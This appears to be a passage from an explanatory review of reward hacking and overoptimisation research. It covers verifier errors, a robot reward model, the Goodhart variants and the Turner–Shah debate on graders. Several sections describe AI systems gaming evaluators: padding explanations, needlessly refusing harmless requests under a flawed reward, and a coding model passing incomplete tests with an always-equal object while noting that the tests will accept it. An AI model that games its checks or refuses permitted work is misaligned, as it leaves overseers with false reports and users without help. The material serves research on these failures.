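$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

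and for reinforcement learning

$$\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right), \qquad R = \beta d$$

Best-of-n loses its whole gain at $d = \alpha/\beta$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Reinforcement learning loses its whole gain at $d = \exp(\alpha/\beta)$, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

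If, for illustration, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-n, gold reward peaks at 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. It returns to zero at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples. A developer using best-of-n would therefore run out of computing power long before losing the whole gain. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update builds on the last.

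One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and that answer had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy's top answer was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are this erratic, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts. The gold model also makes errors, since it scored the pothole above the sponge, which is the usual answer.

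The study did not train a comparison policy on a fixed dataset, so its reinforcement learning curves show overoptimisation without isolating the cause. The best-of-$n$ curves come closer to isolating it, because the policy stays the same as $n$ grows and only the number of its answers scored by the proxy changes. Picking one of the $n$ answers at random would keep average gold reward at zero for every $n$, so both the rise and the fall in gold reward must come from selecting answers by proxy score.

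### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were harder to overoptimise. Under reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as they grew. According to the peak formula, even a small fall in $\beta$ shifts the peak considerably. With $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20.1 nats and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

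Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved the gold reward, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but it didn't appear to exploit the proxy sooner. Gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both policies, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold reward. This is somewhat reassuring, but two policies from the GPT-3 generation can't settle how models that are far more capable would behave.

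The KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not change the gold reward. It only kept the policy from moving as far, much as stopping training early would have. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach a given gold reward and to overoptimise. One reason may be that reinforcement learning also changes the policy in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds to the KL divergence. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward instead made the two methods look much more alike, with reinforcement learning reaching a higher peak gold reward.

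### Training against known errors

These curves show how much optimising an imperfect proxy can lower true reward, but not which of the proxy's errors are responsible. To find that out, experimenters need to know every output's true reward and choose the evaluator's errors themselves. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that allows both.

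The task is to explain the decisions of an access-control program, which allows or blocks an action by an AI agent. The decision depends on features such as the tool, the user's role, the login level and any earlier violations. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a computer can check all of them. A set of features is a sufficient reason for a decision if fixing their values guarantees that decision, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient reason is minimal if dropping any feature from it would break this guarantee.

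The policy, a model with 4 billion parameters, writes a short explanation, and a program lists the features it cites. Precision $P$ is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason. Recall $R$ is the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation covers. The exact reward is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

minus penalties for excessive length and for naming the wrong decision. An explanation that cites eight features when only three matter has a precision of 0.375 and a recall of 1, which gives a reward of about 0.55.

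Arunkumar and colleagues trained the same initial policy against this exact reward and against seven kinds of degraded verifier. Each run lasted 150 steps. The exact verifier scored every output in every run, but the policy learned only from the verifier it was training against. The initial policy had a true reward of 0.731 on programs not used in training.

Before comparing the results, they measured each verifier's errors on a set of test explanations. The *selection error* in the table is the chance that the verifier scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. The mean error is positive if the verifier overrates explanations on average. Where the table gives two final rewards, they come from two runs with different random seeds.

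| Verifier | Flaw | Selection error | Mean error | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Stale rules | Lacks one of the program's rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| AI judge | A language model lists the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |
| Coarse categories | Can't tell some related features apart | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| 5% noise | Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
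| 15% noise | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| 30% noise | Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Outcome only | Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Recall only | Ignores precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |

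Under the exact reward, true reward rose from 0.731 to an average of 0.871, so training on scores for the policy's own outputs was not harmful in itself. Comparing the runs isolates the effect of evaluator error because they share a starting policy and a training method and differ in the verifier. The effect of on-policy feedback can't be measured this way, since every run used it.

### Wrong scores that do little harm

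The verifier with stale rules scored the explanations far too low. By the end of training, its scores averaged 0.619 and 0.458 in the two runs, when the true rewards were 0.875 and 0.840. But it mostly ranked explanations correctly, and the policy learned about as well as under the exact reward. This fits the earlier result that adding a constant to every score leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. A developer who saw only the verifier's scores would have wrongly thought the training had failed.

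The result with the AI judge is an opposite case that supports the same point. At the start of training, the judge overrated the policy's explanations, giving them an average of 0.884 instead of 0.731, and Arunkumar and colleagues informally expected the policy to exploit it. But the selection error was low, and the policy ended up level with the exact-reward runs. The researchers trained against only one judge, in one run, so this doesn't show that AI judges are safe in general.

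The outcome-only verifier had the highest selection error, but the policy hardly exploited it. Nearly every explanation named the right decision and so received full marks. The training method updates the policy only when scores differ within a group of eight explanations, and in 137 of the 150 steps they didn't. A verifier can therefore fail to detect quality without pushing the policy in any particular direction. Most of the training run is then wasted, and what the policy does in the few remaining steps depends partly on luck. In a later repetition, one outcome-only run lost as much true reward as a run against the sufficiency verifier.

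Random misreading did more damage. With ten features and a 15% chance of misreading each one, about 80% of explanations have at least one feature misread. Unlike an unbiased scoring error, this noise doesn't average out, because a misread feature usually makes a precise explanation look worse. The noise therefore lowers the scores of good explanations on average and brings them closer to those of bad ones.

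### Optimism about behaviour the policy can reach

The two verifiers that the policy clearly exploited both gave credit for citing more features. The sufficiency verifier checks whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision, and adding irrelevant ones can never make them insufficient. The recall-only verifier doesn't penalise irrelevant features. The policy learned to pad its explanations under both. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one sufficiency run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations got slightly shorter in words, so a developer who looked for unusually long outputs would have missed the padding.

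On held-out programs, the sufficiency verifier gave the first of these policies a score of 0.940, but the policy's true reward had fallen to 0.667, below its starting value. This is overoptimisation in the strict sense, and the true reward is calculated exactly rather than estimated by a second model.

The direction of a verifier's errors seems to matter as well as their number. The 30% noise verifier had a much higher selection error than the sufficiency verifier, 0.351 against 0.209, but did about the same damage. Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a simple rule to their 13 runs with degraded verifiers:

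$$\text{loss of true reward} \approx c \times \text{selection error} \times \text{share of steps with a usable signal}$$

The loss is relative to the exact-reward runs. The constant $c$ was 1.81 for verifiers that overrate explanations on average and 0.77 for those that underrate them. The proposed reason is that the policy can move towards an overrated behaviour, whereas underrating a behaviour mostly weakens the signal in favour of good behaviour.

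They conclude that policies exploit a verifier's optimism about a behaviour they can reach. Padding was easy to reach, since the initial policy already cited five or six features and only had to mention a few more. But no run made padding harder to reach without changing the verifier, so the evidence that reachability matters is indirect. Some of it comes from a second base model. When that model started from a weak initial policy, training against the sufficiency verifier gave only 0.017 less true reward than training against the exact reward. From a stronger initial policy, the gap was 0.087, with a standard error of about 0.03. For the main model, though, a stronger start made no clear difference.

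Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and hardware, and the direction of the effect was more consistent than its size. The sufficiency verifier reduced true reward in all ten repetitions, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, below the original average of 0.218, and none of the explanations they tested accounts for the difference. Overrating verifiers again did more damage for a given selection error, about 3.2 times as much (95% interval 1.0 to 10.5). Their rule can therefore help judge which verifiers are riskier, but not predict how much true reward a developer will lose.

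A similar weakness appears in models that answer questions about images. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained such models to answer harmless requests and refuse dangerous ones. One reward gave credit for sharing words with a reference answer. Another added credit for mentioning things in the image, but a program checked this by matching keywords, so a response could earn the credit by listing objects without using them in an answer.

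A large model acting as judge classified more responses as reward hacking when the reward included the keyword check. The rate rose at all four model sizes, but the smallest model's increase, from 25.5% to 27.7%, amounts to only about seven of the 320 test questions. On a separate task with charts, Yao and colleagues used a strong model to check the visual evidence, and the rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. This suggests that extra checks help only if they are hard to satisfy by accident or by padding. However, the task changed along with the checker, so the different results may not be due to the checker alone.

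### Failures that grow alongside success

So far, exploits have shown up as a fall in true reward, or at least a smaller gain, but they can also spread while the policy gets better at its task. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of several. The evaluator was Robometer, a reward model that estimates the probability that an attempt succeeded from images of it. The simulator recorded which drawers had actually moved.

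By a common measure of accuracy, Robometer looked good. A randomly chosen success from the initial policy had an 85.0% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen failure. But the failures were of two kinds. In 72 of them, the robot opened the wrong drawer, and in the other 352 it mostly accomplished little. A success had a 91.4% chance of outscoring a failure of the second kind but only a 53.9% chance of outscoring a wrong-drawer failure, which is barely better than a coin flip. The overall figure is the weighted average:

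$$\frac{72}{424}\times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424}\times 0.914 = 0.850$$

The easy failures make up most of the average, so they hide the reward model's inability to recognise the hard ones.

Luo and colleagues trained the robot five times against Robometer and five times against the simulator's own record of how far the middle drawer had opened. The table gives the average changes in percentage points:

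| Outcome | Share before training | Mean Robometer score | Change with Robometer | Change with simulator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | +10.2 | +13.9 |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | +10.9 | +1.6 |
| Other failure | 68.8% | about 0.18 | −21.1 | −15.5 |

Training with Robometer's reward raised the robot's success rate, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer nearly twice as often as before. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed this. The simulator's reward raised success by at least as much with no clear increase in wrong-drawer failures, so the extra failures came from Robometer's errors and not from reinforcement learning itself. As in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, both groups learned from their own behaviour, so the comparison isolates the effect of the evaluator's errors.

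The covariance formula for the tilted policy explains why both outcomes grew. Let $f(y)$ be 1 if an attempt belongs to some class $c$ and 0 otherwise. The average of $f$ is then the share of that class, $p_\eta(c)$, and the formula becomes

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,p_\eta(c) = p_\eta(c)\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\eta[\hat r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}_\eta[\hat r]\big)$$

A class of attempts becomes more common if its mean score is above the mean for all attempts. Here the overall mean was 0.32, so successes at 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures at 0.61 both became more common at the expense of the other failures. Robometer only had to score the wrong drawer above the robot's average attempt for this to happen, not above the right drawer.

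This also lets a developer predict exploitation before any training, by running the initial policy, sorting its outputs into classes, and seeing which kinds of failure score above the average. Luo and colleagues tried this on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube and leave a decoy cube alone. The initial policy chose cubes by their position, so stacking the decoy mostly took the place of stacking the red cube, and the relevant comparison was between the scores of those two outcomes.

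They made predictions for three arrangements of the cubes. In one, Robometer gave decoy stacks a mean score of 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55, so they predicted that decoy stacks would become more common. Training raised the share of attempts that ended in decoy stacks from 20% to 69%. In the other two arrangements they predicted no increase, and decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero. The rule gave the right direction of change in all nine studies they report, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training.

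The method needs someone to think of the relevant kind of failure, label it, and work out which outcomes compete with each other. It can't detect a failure that the initial policy never produces. All nine studies come from two simple tasks, so the method may work less well when outputs are harder to sort into a few classes.

Luo and colleagues confirmed their diagnosis by changing the images that Robometer scored. After each attempt, they returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its original place in the simulation and rendered the images again. Moving the wrong drawer could then no longer raise the score, and the mean score of wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19. Training on these scores raised the success rate by 14.1 points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. The results were similar on a physical robot, where the policies trained with the original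 scores opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.8% for those trained with the corrected scores and 8.3% for the initial policy.

Stronger optimisation can turn this situation into ordinary overoptimisation. In another set of experiments, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that steered the robot's movements. One training method concentrated on the few highest-scoring patterns. Wrong-drawer failures were common among those patterns, so these failures came to dominate and the success rate fell.

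### Whether training creates exploits or keeps them

An exploit that is common after training may have been just as common before it, so measuring the effect of training requires comparing the same prompts or tasks before and after. Luo and colleagues did this for a second initial policy, using 512 fixed starting situations and five runs against Robometer. Across the runs, 189 other failures and 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures after training. This initial policy already opened the wrong drawer in 16.6% of its attempts, so training spread an existing behaviour to situations where the robot had previously done something else.

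Yao and colleagues proposed a test that requires only a judge's verdicts and the training reward. Their *reward hacking rate* is the share of the trained model's responses that the judge classifies as hacking. Their *newly rewarded failure rate* is the same share, counted only on prompts where the trained model's response gets a higher training reward than the response of the supervised model it started from. If the second rate is higher than the first, they conclude that training has created new failures. The second rate was higher in several settings, for both the smallest and largest models.

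This conclusion doesn't follow, because the test doesn't check whether the supervised model's response was already hacking. Suppose a supervised model needlessly refuses 40 out of 100 requests, and the trained model refuses the same 40 in fewer words. Yao and colleagues' rewards subtract 0.01 per word, so all 40 refusals earn a higher reward. Suppose 20 of the 60 good answers also earn more. The hacking rate is 40%, and the newly rewarded failure rate is 40 out of the 60 responses whose reward rose, or 67%, even though training created no new failures. The test shows that gains in reward are concentrated on bad responses, but not that those responses used to be good.

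Their other results are better evidence that training did harm. The judge also scored pairs of responses, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after, on a scale from 0 to 10. For the smallest model, a reward based only on whether the model answered or refused lowered the average quality score by 0.98 points, while the reward that also compared responses with a reference answer raised it by 0.21. The training method was the same, so the difference again comes from the evaluator.

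The harmful reward encouraged needless refusals because refusing everything was easy to learn and scored better than answering everything. The reward gave 1.5 points for answering a harmless request and −1.5 for refusing it. For a dangerous request, it gave 3 points for refusing and −3 for answering. The training data had 415 harmless requests and 234 dangerous ones. Ignoring small adjustments for length and repetition, a model that refused everything would average 0.12 points, and one that answered everything would average −0.12. Refusing everything was still far from the best strategy, since a model that answered only the harmless requests would average 2.04.

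Borderline requests made hacking worse, because this reward gave 2 points for refusing them and only 0.5 for answering. When Yao and colleagues added such requests to the training and test data, the smallest model's hacking rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1%. Larger models did better but still had the problem. With only clear-cut requests, the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, had a hacking rate of 18.3%, but the judge scored 54.9% of its responses below those of the supervised model it started from.

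The supervised models in this study were the starting points for reinforcement learning and had no further training themselves, so they are not matched controls. To isolate the effect of feedback on a policy's own outputs, Yao and colleagues would have needed another group of models trained for just as long on the same prompts, but with responses the models had not written themselves.

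## Whether the policy has to intend or understand the exploitation

Luo and colleagues' robot learned to open the wrong drawer more often, although all its training ever took from Robometer was a score. Researchers still often call this kind of optimisation "adversarial", and the word can mean at least four things:

- *Selection*: some process keeps outputs that the evaluator overrates and discards others.
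- *Search*: repeated updates lead the policy to exploits that it almost never produced at first.
- *Modelling*: the policy contains information about what the evaluator will accept.
- *Aim*: the policy pursues a high score as such, and would choose it over a good result if it couldn't have both.

The pressure towards exploits needs only selection and search. The policy gradient contains the policy's probabilities and the evaluator's scores, but no term for understanding or intent. In the three-output example, the policy can consist of three adjustable numbers, which can't represent an evaluator, yet the exploit C still becomes the dominant output. Best-of-n needs only selection, because the policy never changes.

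Search matters because selection alone is unlikely to find very rare outputs. Suppose an exploit combines ten independent habits, each of which appears in 10% of the policy's outputs. All ten occur together once in ten billion outputs, so best-of-n would need about that many samples to find the exploit. Suppose also that the evaluator overrates each habit separately by one point. Tilting the policy then multiplies the odds of each habit by $e^\eta$. At $\eta \approx 2.2$, each habit appears in half of the outputs, and all ten occur together in about one in a thousand. At $\eta \approx 4.4$, each appears in 90% of the outputs, and all ten occur together in 35%.

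Training reaches the combination without any search for it, because the evaluator gives credit for each part. If the evaluator rewarded only the full set of ten, the policy would almost certainly never sample it, and training would have nothing to reinforce.

### Comparison with an attack on an image classifier

The word "adversarial" also brings to mind adversarial examples, which are images slightly altered to make a neural network misclassify them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* calls research on such attacks closely related to its own subject. In a typical attack, a program starts with a photo that the network classifies correctly. It uses the network's gradient to calculate how each pixel affects the score of a wrong class, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises that score.

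Both processes select for a high score, but the attack searches far more efficiently. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. In a linear classifier whose weights all have the same size $w$, shifting every value by $\epsilon$ in the right direction raises the score by $150{,}528\,w\epsilon$. Shifting every value by $\epsilon$ in a random direction typically changes the score by only $\sqrt{150{,}528}\,w\epsilon$, or about $388\,w\epsilon$. The best of a million random attempts raises it by about $1{,}900\,w\epsilon$, just over 1% of the increase from a single gradient step. Reinforcement learning falls between these extremes because it normally uses only the evaluator's scores, not its gradient, but each update builds on the last.

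The attack also limits how far the image can change, so a person would still recognise the original object. The correct answer therefore stays the same, and any increase in the wrong class's score is evaluator error. In reinforcement learning, the quality of the outputs can change along with their scores.

The attacking program has a full copy of the classifier. A policy starts without a copy of its evaluator, but a large language model has plenty of capacity to learn what the evaluator accepts. The person who runs the attack wants the classifier to fail, whereas a developer who trains a policy wants the evaluator to be right, so if training involves an adversary, it has to be the policy.

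### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can destroy the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy.

In the *regressional* variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, as in the earlier formula for how selection divides between quality and noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, calls this the easiest variant to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can correct the estimates. But if all the scores are equally noisy, the correction shrinks them all in the same proportion, so the estimates become more accurate but the same output still ranks first.

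In the *extremal* variant, optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Sometimes the proxy was only ever an approximation, like a straight line that fits a gentle curve well within the range of the data and badly beyond it. Sometimes the relationship itself changes, as it may when an instrument reads systematically low in winds too fast for it to handle. *Embedded Agency* notes that this variant is harder to anticipate, because the change can be sharp and typical outputs don't reveal it.

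In the *causal* variant, acting on the proxy breaks its correlation with the goal. Informative answers may tend to be longer, so length predicts quality, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative.

The *adversarial* variant requires another agent with different goals. In a story about colonial India, the British authorities paid for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect the reward. Strategic classification, in which people adjust their behaviour to a model that classifies them, is a related case. Manheim and Garrabrant explain that such an agent causes harm through regressional, extremal or causal effects. An opponent therefore exploits weaknesses that blind optimisation can also find, but may find them sooner.

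The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful. It also points out that the taxonomy defines this category by the agents involved but defines the regressional and extremal categories statistically. The post's author was less sure that this mismatch is a problem and has since largely accepted it. The mismatch matters for reward hacking because one exploit can belong to two categories. Padding an answer is extremal if extra length used to indicate quality and no longer does, and it is also adversarial if the policy pads to fool the evaluator.

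*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes the eventual fall in its gold-reward curves mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. The researchers expected no adversarial effects in their results because they thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate the proxy. If they were right, selection and search alone produced the overoptimisation they measured, but they didn't test what their policies represented. They warned that the curves might not hold for models capable of adversarial strategies.

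Training a policy with rewards looks a little like paying for cobras. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of the cobra effect, the incentive adds the metric $M$ to the agent's original goal:

$$G_{\text{new}} = G_{\text{old}} + M$$

Whether reward changes a neural network's goals in this way is disputed.

### Turner's argument about graders

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that developers shouldn't build agents whose goal is to get high evaluations from a grader. He imagines a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. She could make him care about working hard or about plans that she would evaluate as working hard.

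At first the two versions of the boy behave alike. But the boy who cares about evaluations gains as much from a flaw in his mother's judgement as from real work. If she has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously favours plans that involve him, this boy starts spending more time near the teacher. As he gets cleverer, he finds larger flaws.

An agent of this kind has a motive to look for inputs that fool its grader. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so some will probably fool any grader we know how to build. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an agent of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the agent.

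An agent that holds the intended value can also make mistakes when it evaluates its plans. For example, a boy who values hard work might wrongly believe that brain surgery by a friend would make him more hardworking. But a plan that only fools his judgement is a failure by his own standards, so he has a reason to avoid such plans.

Turner's argument is about what a trained agent wants. He doesn't object to using a grader in training to teach an agent the intended value.

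He also claims that reward shapes a network without necessarily becoming its goal. In policy-gradient training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded output. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and move it.

Selecting for reward doesn't determine what a robot ends up pursuing, because other outcomes can occur whenever the reward does. If the robot gets a reward exactly when it reaches the only red object in a room, training selects equally for reaching red objects and for getting rewards. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes without making that their main goal.

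He limits the claim to methods such as policy gradients and accepts that an agent explicitly designed to maximise reward would pursue it. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection by the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments showing which ones.

Turner has since revised his assumption that a network wouldn't have a concept of reward early in training, because a language model has already read about rewards before its reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously.

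Even if Turner is right, policies will still learn exploits. He points out that almost all the reward hacking seen in language models consists of unintended solutions, such as hard-coding the answers to unit tests. Training can strengthen a tendency to hard-code answers whether or not a high score is the model's goal.

### Shah's replies

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thinks the argument about graders is important but disagrees that developers should avoid such designs. He mainly objects that Turner compares a flawed grader with a perfectly instilled value.

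Shah argues that any AI system that achieves difficult things has to select strongly among plans, and that in nearly every proposal the information about which plans are good comes from people. If that information is slightly distorted, strong selection will favour the wrong plans, whether the agent is designed to get high evaluations or to have values of its own. The first kind of agent may trick its grader, and the second may have the wrong values.

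A mother might end up with a son who values challenging work, takes harder courses, and gets worse grades. Similarly, a developer who wants an agent to make diamonds might accidentally reward it for making pictures of diamonds. The agent could then pursue pictures very effectively without trying to fool anyone.

Turner replies that values don't have to be perfect. A value can lose some influence, or fail in unusual situations, and still lead to good results, because the agent isn't searching for its flaws. Shah agrees that removing one small piece of a value needn't be disastrous. He is more worried about values that are aimed at the wrong thing, since the agent then optimises hard for it. He also thinks a grader can be imperfect, as long as it is robust enough that the agent can't exploit its errors.

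Shah also doesn't think that considering only two or three plans automatically makes an agent safer. Those plans aren't random, so their safety depends on how the agent came up with them.

Shah also argues that graders may still be needed in training. A developer who wants to instil a value has to recognise behaviour that reflects it, so research on better evaluation remains useful even if nobody wants an agent that cares about evaluations. Shah expects most near-term systems to have direct goals of their own, even if developers use such methods to build them. He thinks agents that do care about evaluations have one advantage, since developers don't have to settle every value in advance. If nobody knows yet whether diamonds or sapphires are better, the evaluator can favour plans that help people find out.

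Much of the disagreement between Turner and Shah disappears once we separate what motivates an agent from the signal used to train it. Both accept that an agent motivated by evaluations has an incentive to find the evaluator's errors, and neither objects to using a grader in training. They still disagree about which kind of agent would be easier to get right. Turner thinks it is much easier to instil good enough values than to build a grader that withstands a capable agent, while Shah finds it unclear which is better.

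Shah's reply is more relevant to training, because a developer who uses reinforcement learning to instil a value has to rely on an imperfect evaluator. If a reward model overrates apologies, training may produce a policy that is strongly disposed to apologise but has no interest in its score. Turner's preferred design doesn't remove this pressure. But his argument identifies another danger, which is that an agent that wants high scores could keep looking for new evaluator errors after training ends, when updates no longer select for exploiting them.

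### Testing whether a policy can predict its evaluator

It is easier to test whether a policy models its evaluator than whether it aims to exploit the evaluator's flaws, since researchers can ask a model what it expects an evaluator to accept. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, asked a model this at many points during training. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on 3,200 programming problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests that a solution passed in an incomplete test suite with three known loopholes. One loophole let a program return an object that counts as equal to anything the test compares it with.

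A complete test suite measured true reward but was not used in training. A solution counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete suite and below 0.1 on the complete one. The proxy pass rate rose to 0.86, while the true pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. The hack rate levelled off at about 65%.

The researchers tested what the model could predict by showing each saved version the same problems with finished solutions. They asked whether the solution solved the problem, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and whether there was a specific way it could pass despite failing the task. The model received no test results. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each answer from 0 to 5. The combined score, $\Phi$, is the share of known hacks for which all three answers got at least 4.

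The graders judged how clear and specific the answers were, without test results to check them against, so a confident but wrong answer about correctness could score well. The question about loopholes gives better evidence, because it is hard to explain by accident how a known hack gets past the tests.

The scores for judging correctness crossed the researchers' threshold at about step 27, those for predicting the evaluator at about step 47, and those for explaining the loophole at about step 103. The combined score reached 0.35 near step 124. Sustained hacking, defined as a hack rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations, began about 40 steps later, near step 164. The length of this gap depends on the thresholds, but the researchers report the same order for nearby values of the $\Phi$ threshold.

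However, a model can start hacking before it shows any sign of understanding that it is doing so. In one example that Beigi and colleagues follow through training, the model already uses the always-equal object at step 40, and in its reasoning it treats the trick as a correct solution. By step 80 it expresses doubt, and by step 140 it states plainly that the submission doesn't solve the problem but will pass the tests. We would expect this order if selection and search are enough to produce an exploit.

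The combined score $\Phi$ also helped predict later hacking. Among versions of the model with a current hack rate below 5%, the average rate 20 steps later was 37% if $\Phi$ was high and 5% if it was low. But the comparison doesn't control for training step. Versions with a high $\Phi$ probably came from later in training, so $\Phi$ may have predicted hacking partly because those versions were closer to its onset.

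Beigi and colleagues also looked for the same abilities in the network's internal activations. For each ability, they subtracted the average activation on low-scoring examples from the average on high-scoring ones. This gave a direction $v$, and they reduced the component of an activation $h$ along that direction:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\frac{v^\top h}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Doing this for all three abilities lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points. Coding accuracy in a setting without an evaluator barely changed, falling from 0.61 to 0.59. This suggests that modelling the evaluator contributed to the hacking, even though exploitation doesn't require it in general. But the change also produced more ordinary failures, so it wasn't a clean way to remove the exploits.

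The same training gave different results for other models:

| Model | Final $\Phi$ | Final hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.74 | above 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| OLMo 7B, base | 0.60 | 0.45–0.50 |
| OLMo 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.68 | above 0.48 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.65 | 0.45–0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.82 | 0.48 |

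The smallest model developed little of either, while the base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave similar results across all three families. The effect of size above 7 billion is less clear. The 14-billion-parameter figures match those from the main run, which used an instruction-tuned model, and the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model wasn't far behind on $\Phi$. The researchers also list a 32-billion-parameter model in their set-up but give no results for it.

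### Why predicting the evaluator is not the same as wanting a high score

Instruction-tuned Llama had the highest $\Phi$ in the table but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models of its size. A model that can predict the evaluator's verdict may use that ability to write solutions that are correct and pass.

Changing the reward during training separates understanding from exploitation more clearly. At about step 180, when the hack rate was 40%, Beigi and colleagues copied the 14-billion-parameter model and continued training the copy with the complete test suite as the reward. Its hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later reached 3%. But $\Phi$ stayed at about 0.73, so the model could still explain the loopholes it had almost stopped using.

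When the researchers restored the incomplete suite after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The surviving ability may have helped, but selection would speed up the return anyway, because 3% of the solutions were still hacks. If the log-odds of hacking grow at a constant rate, going from 3% to 25% takes less than a third as long as going from 0.01% to 25%.

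In other copies, the researchers closed two of the three loopholes without telling the model. Hacking shifted towards the remaining loophole, which accounted for 85% to 91% of all hacks. Ordinary reinforcement would produce this shift, since only one kind of hack still earned a reward, so the shift does not establish that the model was pursuing its score by whatever means were left. The model's ability to explain the remaining loophole improved 12 to 17 steps before its use of that loophole rose, which again suggests that the model understood the loophole but does not show whether it intended to exploit it.

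The reasoning at step 140 comes closer to suggesting intent: "The tests will still accept it, so I'll submit." But Turner warns that statements about reward are ambiguous. A model that makes one may mean only that it wants to do well, may be repeating ideas about AI that it has read, may want the score for some further purpose, or may value the score for its own sake.

Turner's definition of a reward optimiser suggests a more direct test. Researchers would repeatedly offer the model a choice between completing the task and getting a higher reward without completing it. A model that reliably chose the higher reward, in many settings and without instructions to do so, would show that it was aiming for reward.

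Beigi and colleagues didn't run this test. They did ask each saved version of the model a set of questions unrelated to coding, and found that $\Phi$ explained 77% of the variation in how often the answers were misaligned. This suggests that training changed more than the model's coding habits. But $\Phi$ and the rate of misaligned answers both rose during training, and the questions gave the model no information about an evaluator, so the answers can't show whether it was pursuing a high score.

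## Performative prediction: when the data depends on the model being judged

Training a policy against an evaluator changes the outputs that the evaluator judges. Ordinary prediction models can change their own data too. If a navigation app shows a side road as the fastest way home from a concert, enough drivers may take it to cause a traffic jam. If a bank charges a customer more interest on a loan because it predicts that they will probably default, the extra cost makes default more likely.

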